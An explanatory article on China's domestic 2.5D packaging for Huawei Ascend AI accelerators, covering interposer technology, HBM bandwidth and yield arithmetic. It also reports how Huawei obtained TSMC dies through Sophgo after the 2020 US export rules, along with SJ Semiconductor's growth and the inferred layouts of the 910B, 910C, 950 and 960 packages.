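# China's domestic 2.5D packaging for Huawei Ascend accelerators

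## What is 2.5D packaging, and why does an Ascend accelerator need it?

2.5D packaging builds one large chip out of several smaller ones. The manufacturer places pieces of silicon called dies side by side on a thin, finely wired layer called an interposer, then mounts the interposer on a package substrate, the laminated board that connects the finished package to the circuit board. In an AI accelerator, some of the dies are logic dies, which do the computing, and the rest are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. The "2.5" means the method is halfway between 2D and 3D. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, a 2023 paper by Hou, Lee and colleagues from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, explains that a true 3D structure stacks working circuits on top of each other, whereas an interposer has no functional circuits of its own.

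Ascend is a family of AI accelerators designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) describes it as a processor specialised for deep learning, with separate cores for matrix arithmetic and vector operations. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the version Huawei sold as its flagship in 2024 has two compute dies and eight memory stacks in one package, so ten pieces of silicon must be joined without a fault.

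### Why the memory has to sit beside the processor

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) describes and then tests the standard account, in which the time per token for a single user is roughly the number of bytes to read divided by the memory bandwidth. *StrataCL* (2026) reports that each die of the Ascend 910C has 64 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Reading all 64 gigabytes takes 40 milliseconds, so the die can do it at most 25 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

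Serving many users together helps because the chip can then read the weights once for many tokens. But software must still do many operations on each byte fetched to keep the arithmetic units busy. For the older Ascend 910A, *SGEMM-cube* (2025) calculates about 213 operations per byte by dividing 256 trillion operations per second by 1.2 terabytes per second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth improves more slowly than computing speed, so the gap is widening.

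The standard account overstates how much extra bandwidth helps fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports tests of four Nvidia processors generating text for one user with small models. The slow L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the fast H100 reached only 27%, so extra bandwidth doesn't bring a proportional gain in speed on that kind of work. Still, 27% of the H100's peak is about 900 gigabytes per second, far more than ordinary memory wiring delivers.

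One HBM3 stack carries about 21 times as much data per second as a 64-bit interface to DDR5, the usual server memory, mostly because it has 16 times as many data wires. Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the rate per wire. In an example from Synopsys (2021), a maker of chip-design software, the DDR5 interface runs at 4.8 gigabits per second per wire, for a total of 38.4 gigabytes per second. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, each only a third faster at 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 0.8 terabytes per second, based on figures in Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. The next standard, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits and reaches 2 terabytes per second, according to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025).

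A circuit board or package substrate can't route a thousand or so wires between two neighbouring chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, but an interposer can. *Occamy* (2025), which describes a research processor with HBM2E memory, reports interposer wires 2.5 micrometres wide, repeated every 4.1 micrometres and less than 4.9 millimetres long. At that spacing, 1,024 wires fit into a strip about 4.2 millimetres across. An interposer also lets contacts sit closer together. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives a spacing of 30 to 60 micrometres for microbumps, the tiny joints between a die and an interposer, and 150 to 200 micrometres for the solder bumps that connect to a package substrate. On a square grid, 1,024 contacts take up about 2 square millimetres at a spacing of 45 micrometres and about 31 at 175, not counting contacts for power.

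A 2026 standard could remove the need for an interposer. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* describes how it puts HBM4 memory behind a 512-bit interface, narrow enough for ordinary organic substrates. Each wire has to run four times as fast to match HBM4. The standard is too new to have shaped the Ascend packages already in service, which still need 2.5D integration to connect HBM to the compute die. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the same requirement and adds that limited interposer and stacking capacity, along with short HBM supply, has repeatedly constrained accelerator production.

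### The build in order

The usual comparison is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), who are outside analysts, describe its main variant step by step in *AI Expansion*. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 conference paper by TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives the same outline.

The process begins with the logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across on which a chip factory has printed the logic dies. In the next step, called bumping, a firm sputters metal onto the wafer, patterns it by lithography, electroplates it and etches away the excess, leaving a field of microbumps. Fine needles then touch every die on the wafer to test whether it works. Chen and Li (2025), in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a brokerage summary of a Chinese packaging company's prospectus, call this wafer test a necessary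 step in advanced packaging because the chips and the packaging work are both expensive. Dies that pass are called known-good dies, although the cost model in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) allows for defective dies that pass by mistake. The HBM stacks also have to be known-good before assembly.

The interposer starts as a blank silicon wafer. Its maker etches deep, narrow holes partway through the wafer, lines them with an insulator and a barrier metal, and fills them with copper. These are the through-silicon vias (TSVs), which will later carry power and signals up from below. The maker then adds several layers of copper wiring and a set of contact pads on top. An interposer of this type has no transistors, so Patel and colleagues call it inaccurate to describe it as a 65-nanometre product, as people often do.

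A bonding machine then sets the logic dies and memory stacks face down on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to form the joints. Resin called underfill fills the narrow gap under the dies to protect the microbumps from mechanical stress. Moulding encases the dies from above in more resin, and polishing levels the surface.

The vias are still buried, so the manufacturer turns the wafer over and grinds the back of the interposer from roughly 775 micrometres thick to about 100, exposing the copper. Larger solder bumps then go onto the exposed vias. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) also describes an alternative flow in which the back of the interposer is finished before any dies are attached, with a temporary carrier wafer supporting it during the work. This avoids putting expensive dies through the grinding step, but the manufacturer then has to handle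 a bare interposer about 100 micrometres thick.

A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own set of dies, and a second soldering step fixes each module to a package substrate. This soldering is difficult because silicon and organic laminate expand by different amounts when heated, so both parts bend, but every bump still has to make contact. Hou and colleagues list "near-perfect yield" as a requirement for both this step and making the interposer. The finished package then goes through a final electrical test, burn-in (running the part under stress to bring out early failures) and a trial under system conditions.

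Bumping, interposer making and via exposure resemble chip fabrication and use its tools for lithography, etching, film deposition, electroplating and polishing. Die placement, underfill, moulding, sawing and substrate mounting come from traditional packaging, but with much tighter tolerances. The American packaging firm Amkor (2018) labels via exposure and bumping "MEOL", the middle end of the line, between the chip factory and the packaging plant. *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of SJ Semiconductor, the Jiangyin company that leads this business in China, claims that advanced packaging is closer to wafer fabrication than to traditional packaging in cleanliness, precision and automation. The process steps support this claim, although the company has a motive for making it, since it also claims an advantage over rivals that grew out of traditional packaging.

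The mixture affects who can do the work. According to Patel and colleagues, packaging and test firms such as ASE and Amkor had to buy their silicon interposers from a chip foundry. Assembly also has two steps, chip-on-wafer and on-substrate, which different companies can do. Liang and Yeh, in *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus*, describe TSMC doing the first step and outside packaging firms doing the second. So a firm with plenty of "CoWoS-like capacity" may be able to do only the easier on-substrate step and may have no interposers.

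### Silicon, organic and bridge interposers

A silicon interposer is a single piece of silicon with TSVs and the finest wiring. Large ones are difficult to make because one lithography exposure covers at most about 858 square millimetres, the reticle limit (TSMC's engineers use 830), and anything larger needs several exposures stitched together. TSMC's *CoWoS* product page lists a maximum interposer size of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres.

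An organic interposer replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. The wiring is coarser, with lines 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart in TSMC's version, but the material is relatively flexible and absorbs some of the stress between the dies and the substrate.

A bridge interposer is organic or moulded material with small silicon bridges embedded only where two dies need dense wiring between them. Hu and colleagues developed TSMC's version because defects ruin too many very large silicon interposers. Small bridges avoid most of that loss, and the maker can discard defective ones before embedding them. Intel embeds the bridges in the package substrate itself, according to *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026).

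### How many pieces come from one wafer

Factories count capacity in wafers and customers count accelerators, so estimates of output need a way to convert between them. For a 300 mm wafer and pieces of area S in square millimetres, a usual approximation is:

**N ≈ (π × 150²) / S − (π × 300) / √(2S)**

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a piece. The second term subtracts the incomplete pieces around the rim, and is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square piece. For a die of 665 square millimetres, the terms are 106 and 26, which leaves about 80 dies.

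The same formula works for interposers, which lose more of the wafer at its edge. A wafer fits about 62 interposers of one reticle (830 square millimetres) but only about 15 of three reticles, a quarter as many for three times the area. Hu and colleagues raise the same problem with silicon interposers larger than three reticles. These are gross counts, which ignore the width of the saw cuts and include defective pieces. For very large or elongated pieces, the real number also depends on how the rectangles fit the circle.

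### Compound yield and late failures

Yield is the share of pieces that come out working. If a package needs n placements and any bad one ruins it, the assembly yield is the product of the individual yields:

**Y = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ**

Ten placements at 99% each give 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model from Tsinghua University, use this form and multiply by one further factor for mounting the interposer on the substrate. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, go down a level and raise the yield of a single joint to the number of joints. That shows how strict 99% is. On a die with 100,000 microbumps, all of them essential, it permits about one bad joint in ten million. (Many bumps carry power in parallel, so the real requirement is somewhat looser.)

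Multiplying placement yields assumes that failures are independent. Warpage can spoil several joints at once, so a real line's yield may be higher or lower than the figure calculated from its average placement yield.

A die that fails at wafer test can be discarded alone, but a joint that fails after bonding usually means losing the other nine pieces too, because solder, underfill and moulding hold them in place. Liang and Yeh describe the loss of HBM in such cases as irrecoverable. Testing earlier would help, but the chip-on-wafer order makes that difficult. Amkor's *TSV Package Architectures and Trade Offs* (2018) warns that suitable testing cannot begin until all the dies are in place and assembly is complete. Amkor preferred to add spare circuits, repair the package after assembly, or mount the interposer on its substrate before adding some or all of the dies.

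Under Feng and Ma's formula, the line loses 1/Y − 1 sets of known-good dies for every good package, where Y now includes the mounting step. The table assumes ten placements and a mounting yield of 99%. The rates are illustrative, not measurements from any factory.

| Yield of each placement | Yield of ten placements | Yield including mounting | Sets of good dies and memory lost per 100 good packages |
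|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 12 |
| 98% | 82% | 81% | 24 |
| 95% | 60% | 59% | 69 |

Feng and Ma estimated that 2.5D packaging, including wasted dies, made up about half the manufacturing cost of a 900-square-millimetre system on a 7-nanometre process. Failed placements also reduce the number of accelerators a company can build from a fixed stock of memory. A line that places each die successfully 95% of the time instead of 99% gets about a third fewer working packages from the same HBM, even if it has spare machines.

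## How were Ascend chips made and packaged before and after Huawei lost TSMC?

Huawei presented the first Ascend 910 in August 2019 at Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), Huawei's slides for the talk, lists eight pieces of silicon in the package: a compute die of 456 square millimetres, an input/output die of 168, four HBM stacks of 96 each and two dummy dies of 110 each. Huawei added the dummy dies, which do no computing, to make the package mechanically uniform. The total area is 1,228 square millimetres, or 1,008 without the dummies. Even with no gaps between them, the eight pieces would cover about 1.4 times the reticle limit, so a silicon interposer under all of them would have needed stitched exposures.

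TSMC made the compute die on its 7-nanometre N7+ process, according to the chip-analysis firm TechInsights. The firm thinks the input/output die came from a cheaper 12- or 16-nanometre process. The four memory stacks held 32 gigabytes in total.

Huawei was already planning larger packages. One design in the slides has two AI dies, an input/output die and 12 HBM2E stacks on an interposer, with extra memory dies stacked underneath the logic. According to the live notes of Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, an audience member asked after the talk about the next generation of HBM and was told that putting memory on top of the logic die creates a heat problem, and that placing it at the side seemed most practical for now.

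Huawei's slides don't name the company that assembled the 910. TSMC is the most likely candidate, because it had done similar work for Huawei before. In 2014 TSMC announced that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, had used CoWoS to join 16-nanometre logic chips to a 28-nanometre input/output chip in a networking processor. But another company could have packaged the 910's TSMC dies. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* compares two versions of a Huawei server processor launched in 2019. Both use the same dies, but they were packaged in different countries with different technologies. So Huawei already had some experience of buying dies separately from their assembly.

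### What the 2020 rules stopped

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send it controlled American goods. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei because its chips were made in Taiwan and had little American content.

In May 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips made abroad to Huawei's own designs, if the factory relied on certain American equipment or software, as all advanced chip factories did. In August it removed the condition about design so that Huawei couldn't get round the rule by buying other companies' standard chips. The May rule already covered Ascend chips, which Huawei designs itself.

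Zafar's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips* explains that the May rule had a 120-day grace period. After 15 September 2020, TSMC needed a licence to ship Huawei any chips or products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TSMC maintains it has shipped nothing to Huawei since that month.

The rules stopped both wafers and packaging because they applied to the product TSMC delivered. A finished CoWoS package of Huawei's design needed a licence, just as a bare wafer did. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* likewise describes Huawei as barred from TSMC's advanced processes and CoWoS lines.

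The cut-off came soon after Huawei began shipping its first servers and cards with the 910 in early 2020. TechInsights then concluded that Huawei could no longer supply systems with the chip, although customers could still rent it through Huawei's cloud service, and that Huawei could not achieve its AI ambitions unless it resolved the sanctions. That forecast was wrong, partly because Huawei found a way to get more TSMC dies.

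After losing TSMC, Huawei had to find substitutes for both wafer fabrication and packaging. Asia Times argues that packaging was easier to replace because China already had a large, sophisticated assembly and test industry, while US sanctions had seriously held back its wafer fabrication. This argument is weaker for 2.5D packaging, which uses much of the same equipment as wafer fabrication.

### The 910B and the supposed move to SMIC

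The obvious replacement for TSMC was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had its own 7-nanometre process. When Huawei released the Ascend 910B, a successor to the Ascend 910, many observers assumed that SMIC made it.

Photographs of the die seemed to support this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives its size as 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, about 666 square millimetres, compared with 456 for the original, even though it has 25 AI cores instead of 32. One would expect a bigger die with fewer cores from a factory that can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. But Huawei had also redesigned the cores, so the size alone couldn't identify the factory.

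In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a 910B and concluded that TSMC had made the die. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and its successor, the 910C, and that every one contained TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis concludes that TSMC made the vast majority of both. The samples are good evidence that TSMC dies were common, but SMIC could still have made some of the dies in chips that weren't sampled.

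The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang et al., 2026) lists 20 AI cores for the 910B and 25 for each 910C die. Since the photographed 910B die has 25, Huawei may be disabling five cores in the 910B, a common way to sell dies with small defects. If so, the same stock of dies could go into either product.

### The dies that came through Sophgo

TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) summarises Reuters reporting that the dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it complied with US export controls. TrendForce also cites a Chinese press report that a founder of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, owned more than 20% of Sophgo, and that Bitmain had early ties to Huawei.

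SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in this way. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis puts the resulting stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies.

These two numbers are consistent with each other and imply a price of about $170 per die. A wafer fits about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers, at no more than $14,000 each. If 70% of the dies worked, Huawei would have needed about 52,000 wafers at roughly $9,700 each, which is a plausible price for the process. But both numbers come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

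The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a lower figure in March 2025. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. "More than 2 million" is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict 2.9 million, but the officials were anonymous and CSIS qualified the claim with "if true".

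Two million dies would make a million 910Cs if the assembler lost none. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, which reports on the CSIS study, gives a figure of about 750,000. If packaging losses explain the whole difference, three in four packages survived assembly. For a package of ten pieces, that is a success rate of about 97% per placement.

SemiAnalysis' estimates also give a rough idea of how long the stockpile could last. The firm put Ascend shipments at about 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* gives an expected output of 653,000 910Cs, with two dies each. If all of these count toward 2025 shipments and every other unit in the two years had one die, shipments would have used about 2 million dies by the end of 2025. That would leave 0.9 million, or around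 eight months' supply at the 2025 rate. Notebookcheck similarly expected the stock to last until the summer of 2026. This calculation leaves out dies lost in packaging. If a quarter of the packages failed, the stock would have run out early in 2026. Using dies from SMIC as well would have made the stockpile last longer.

### How TSMC and Washington responded

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and began an internal investigation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that TSMC told the US government about a possible evasion of the export controls only after TechInsights published its finding. TSMC continued to say it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which can be true of direct sales even if a customer passed the dies on to Huawei.

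In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to customers in China, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List. Notebookcheck writes that the US fined TSMC $1 billion, but Reuters reported in April 2025 only that TSMC might face a penalty of that size.

### What the 910C teardowns found

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its initial analysis of the 910C. In October it reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). A press article that forum user KevinK reposted in *TechInsights Teardown* identifies the memory as HBM2E and adds that the two brands were in separate samples. Both memory makers said they had stopped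 doing business with Huawei once the restrictions took effect. The US did not restrict sales of such memory to China as a whole until December 2024, and by then Huawei had built up a stockpile.

A teardown is the most direct evidence available on where the parts came from, because analysts can compare a die's markings and structure with those of known products. It is much weaker evidence of when Huawei obtained them. The title of KevinK's thread dates the dies to 2020, and another post there says TSMC made them in October 2024. Both dates seem to come from misreading TSMC's reply to the teardown. TSMC said that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, so October 2024 is the date of the earlier analysis. TSMC also said that production and sales of the chip "have been halted since then", which implies that production continued after 2020.

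### Foreign dies still needed Chinese assembly

Huawei got logic chips through Sophgo's purchases and memory from the Korean companies' products, but someone still had to assemble them into accelerators. Unnamed industry sources told the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, as relayed by TrendForce, that a third party ordered the chips and had them shipped to China, where Chinese firms cut them apart and packaged them.

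According to the same sources, this arrangement suited Huawei because a buyer that does its own packaging can order the logic separately, which makes it easier to place the order through another company. A complete Ascend package with its HBM would have been harder to pass off as someone else's product.

The anonymous sources are weak evidence by themselves, but the teardowns support them. Huawei began shipping the 910C in volume in 2025, after TSMC had stopped making the die, so TSMC is very unlikely to have assembled those packages. The mix of Samsung and SK Hynix memory is also consistent with an assembler using whatever stock Huawei had collected. China is therefore by far the most likely place of assembly, though the evidence does not identify the assembler.

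Packaging was probably the most advanced manufacturing step done in China for the 910B and most of the 910C, which limits what "Chinese-made" means for these chips. Huawei's packaging needs therefore grew before its domestic supply of logic dies did. If SemiAnalysis' shipment estimates are right, assembly lines had to produce about half a million good Ascend packages for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025, whichever factory made the dies. A later switch from TSMC dies to SMIC dies would not by itself require more packaging capacity, unless the new packages were larger or failed more often.

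### When volume packaging began in China

SJ Semiconductor's accounts are the best evidence for the date. Its multi-die packaging business brought in 5.3% of revenue in 2022 and more than 56% by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). The business's revenue rose from about 90 million yuan in all of 2022 to about 1.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2025.

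The company's other figures help date the growth between those two points. SJ Semiconductor's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), the announcement of its Shanghai stock listing, gives total revenue and the largest customer's share. Chen and Li give the company's revenue from wafer processing, the bumping and testing work that comes before packaging. The remaining revenue comes mostly from wafer-level and multi-die packaging.

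| Period | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Wafer processing | Remainder | Largest customer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 2023 | 3.04 | 1.62 | 1.42 | 69% |
| 2024 | 4.71 | 1.76 | 2.95 | 73% |
| First half of 2025 | 3.18 | 0.99 | 2.19 | 74% |

The remainder grew by about 0.9 billion yuan in 2023 and 1.5 billion in 2024, while wafer processing grew much more slowly. The company's spending on plant, equipment and other long-term assets more than doubled in 2023, from 1.8 to 4.0 billion yuan. So volume production probably began in 2023 and became large in 2024. Almost all the new business came from one customer, which the listing announcement doesn't name. If the largest customer was the same company in 2022 and 2023, its orders account for all the revenue growth in 2023.

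These figures are audited, so they are more reliable than most in this field, but they measure sales rather than the number of packages. Price changes affect them, and the multi-die category includes 3D as well as 2.5D packaging. The company also does other work for the same customers, so the growth can't be converted directly into a number of Ascend accelerators.

Statements about production itself suggest a similar date, but their sources are less neutral. In a press release about a $700 million funding round, SJSemi called itself the only company in mainland China able to mass-produce silicon-based 2.5D packages as of 2024, and said it had introduced a three-reticle silicon interposer in May 2024. Its 2.5D and 3D businesses had both reached mass production at scale by 2026, according to a Chinese newspaper report relayed by TrendForce.

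SJSemi's claim to be the only producer is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate that 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, unless SJSemi packaged nearly all of them, many used a non-silicon interposer, or some came from packages assembled earlier.

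## What is inside the Ascend packages made since then?

Huawei announces the memory capacity and bandwidth of its Ascend packages but says little about how they are built. Most public knowledge of the dies and interposers comes from photographs, papers by Huawei engineers and analysts' estimates. In the table, an asterisk marks an inference, which is explained below.

| Package | Compute dies | Memory | Bandwidth | Layer under the dies |
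|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 1, about 666 mm² | 64 GB in 4 stacks* | 1.6 TB/s* | An interposer*, type not public |
| 910C | 2, about 666 mm² each | 128 GB in 8 stacks | 3.2 TB/s | Reportedly two silicon interposers on an organic substrate |
| 950PR | 2, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Unknown |
| 950DT | 2, about 400 mm² each | 96 GB or 144 GB in 4 stacks* | 4 TB/s | An interposer*, material unknown |
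| 960DT | Perhaps 4* | 288 GB, perhaps in 8 stacks* | 9.6 TB/s | Unknown |

### The 910B and 910C

The 910B has 64 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The stacks in Huawei's stockpile held 16 gigabytes each, so a 910B needs four. The 910C contains two of the 910B's dies, so the 910B should have half the 910C's bandwidth. The 910B's use of HBM implies that it has some kind of interposer. TechInsights analysed the 910B's packaging in 2024 but released the results only to subscribers.

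The evidence is better for the 910C's two compute dies and eight memory stacks, because Huawei's engineers described them in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The network transceivers are on the compute dies, so the package doesn't need the separate input/output die of the 2019 design. Each stack delivers about 400 gigabytes per second, or 3.1 gigabits per second on each of 1,024 data wires. That speed per wire is normal for HBM2E, the memory found in the teardowns.

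The link between the two dies is the weak point. *StrataCL* rates it at up to 540 gigabytes per second in aggregate, presumably 270 each way, and reports a measured 210 in one direction. Transfers to a different accelerator in the same server reached 170 gigabytes per second. The link's advantage is clearer in delay, which is 0.2 microseconds compared with 0.7 between accelerators. But each die reads its own memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, about eight times as fast as it receives data from the other die's memory.

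Programmers therefore tend to treat a 910C as two processors. To run DeepSeek-R1, a language model made up of many sub-networks called experts, Huawei's engineers gave each die one expert. This avoids splitting an expert's arithmetic across the slow link.

### One interposer or two?

TrendForce, relaying Wccftech, reports that the 910C has two silicon interposers connected through an organic substrate. BestHub's *Inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip* gives the same layout, with one 910B die on each interposer. Both accounts seem to go back to Lennart Heim (@ohlennart), who researches AI chips, so they aren't independent.

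The speed of the link fits this layout. The long side of a 910B die is about 31 millimetres. At the wire spacing of the Occamy research processor, 4.1 micrometres, one layer of a shared interposer could carry about 7,600 wires across that edge. Even at the modest speed of HBM2E, those wires would move about 3 terabytes per second, more than five times as much as the 910C's link. Some of them would have to be grounds, but the rest could still carry much more data than that link does.

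The two-interposer layout is plausible but unconfirmed, because the dies could be what limits the link. If Huawei reused the 910B die unchanged, the link's circuits were already fixed, and a better interposer would not have helped. Chinese industry may also have been able to make a single large interposer, since SJSemi said it had introduced a three-reticle one in May 2024. TechInsights has also examined the 910C, but its public announcement gives no details of the interposer.

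If the report is right, the manufacturer avoided a good deal of difficulty by using two small interposers per package instead of one large one. Two compute dies and eight stacks of 96 square millimetres each, the stack size in the original 910, cover about 2,100 square millimetres, or 2.4 reticles. Half of those dies and stacks cover 1.2 reticles. Both interposer sizes need stitched exposures, but the smaller one needs fewer. By the formula for pieces per wafer, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 47 small interposers, enough for 23 packages, or 19 large ones, enough for 19 packages.

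The bigger saving comes from losing fewer parts. With two interposers, the assembler can test each five-piece module and throw away only the bad ones, instead of losing all ten pieces to one bad joint. At 95% success per placement, 100 good packages would require about 29 extra sets of parts instead of 67, before any losses in mounting. That assumes the assembler can test the modules properly before mounting them. The 910C could also use the same module as the 910B, which would let one line supply both products, but nobody has confirmed that Huawei does this.

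Compared with Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, Huawei gave up bandwidth between the compute dies. Blackwell also has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, but Nvidia advertises 10 terabytes per second between the dies, about 18 times the 910C's figure. BestHub's article estimates a gap of 10 to 20 times. If Nvidia's number counts both directions, each die can receive 5 terabytes per second from the other. That is more than the 4 terabytes per second that half of a B300's memory supplies, so software can treat the package as one large processor with one pool of memory.

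The link between the dies matters little if each die mostly uses its own memory. But if programmers split one large matrix calculation across both dies, the dies have to exchange intermediate results constantly and will often wait for each other.

### Does the 950 still have a silicon interposer?

Huawei presented the Ascend 950 series in its September 2025 roadmap speech, with two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer and memory bandwidth matters most.

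Epoch estimates that both versions have two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres. In *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investor's analysis, Convequity guessed that the 950PR would have just one. A purported photograph of the chip shows two, with what appear to be input/output dies on either side.

Huawei probably made the dies smaller to get more good ones from SMIC. In an illustration by Epoch, a process that gets 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres gets 12% at 800. By the same calculation, about 35% of dies would work at 400 square millimetres and 18% at 666. Smaller dies leave the package with less silicon for computing. The token rates and efficiencies in Huawei's CloudMatrix paper imply about 1.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of 8-bit arithmetic for the 910C. The 950 offers 1 petaflop, although in a more flexible number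 format.

The 950PR's memory is the main reason to doubt that it has a silicon interposer. Huawei calls this memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a type of HBM, but Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The memory modules in the photograph sit too far from the compute dies for HBM, and the announced bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is half that of the 910C. LPDDR at a typical speed of 8.5 gigabits per second per wire would need about 1,500 data wires to reach that bandwidth, while HBM2E would need about 4,100. Ordinary substrates can carry 1,500 wires, especially when the wires lead to several modules around the package.

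The two versions share a compute die, which also gives reason to doubt the LPDDR theory, because LPDDR and HBM need different interfaces. Either the die has both interfaces, or other dies in the package handle the memory, or HiBL is a custom part with an HBM-like interface. Epoch allows for a custom design.

TrendForce reports that the 950PR on sale in Huawei's Atlas 350 card has 112 gigabytes of memory, 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a power rating of 600 watts. The capacity and bandwidth are both exactly seven eighths of the announced figures. The simplest explanation is that the package has eight equal blocks of memory and Huawei disables one, perhaps so that it can sell packages with a defect.

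The 950DT needs denser wiring than an ordinary substrate can provide, because each of its memory stacks must supply 1 terabyte per second, more than standard HBM3 does. Huawei lists 96- and 144-gigabyte versions, both with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to Epoch, the smaller version has four 24-gigabyte stacks. The larger would have four 36-gigabyte stacks.

Dense wiring can be provided by a silicon interposer, an organic interposer or silicon bridges. The wiring in TSMC's organic interposers is about as fine as the wiring that connects HBM in Occamy. Even a confirmed HBM interface therefore wouldn't show which material was used. The 950PR's two dies could be joined through any of these structures or through the substrate, as the 910C's reportedly are. No public teardown of either version has settled the question.

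### The 960 and the four-die patent

In September 2026 Huawei split the planned Ascend 960 into two parts as well, the 960DT for training and the 960PR. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the 960DT will arrive three quarters early and that some of the numbers have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second and is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is double what had been expected.

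These figures suggest a much bigger package. If each memory stack holds 36 gigabytes, the package needs eight to reach 288 gigabytes, and each stack supplies 1.2 terabytes per second. Converge Digest reported that Huawei originally planned for the 960 to double the 950's computing power. Epoch expects SMIC to make both generations on the same process, so most of that gain has to come from more silicon, unless Huawei has greatly improved the design. The obvious way to add it would be to use four dies of 400 square millimetres each. Together with eight memory stacks, they would cover about 2,400 square millimetres, or 2.8 reticles. Input/output dies and gaps would bring the total to around three reticles, the size of SJSemi's largest announced silicon interposer.

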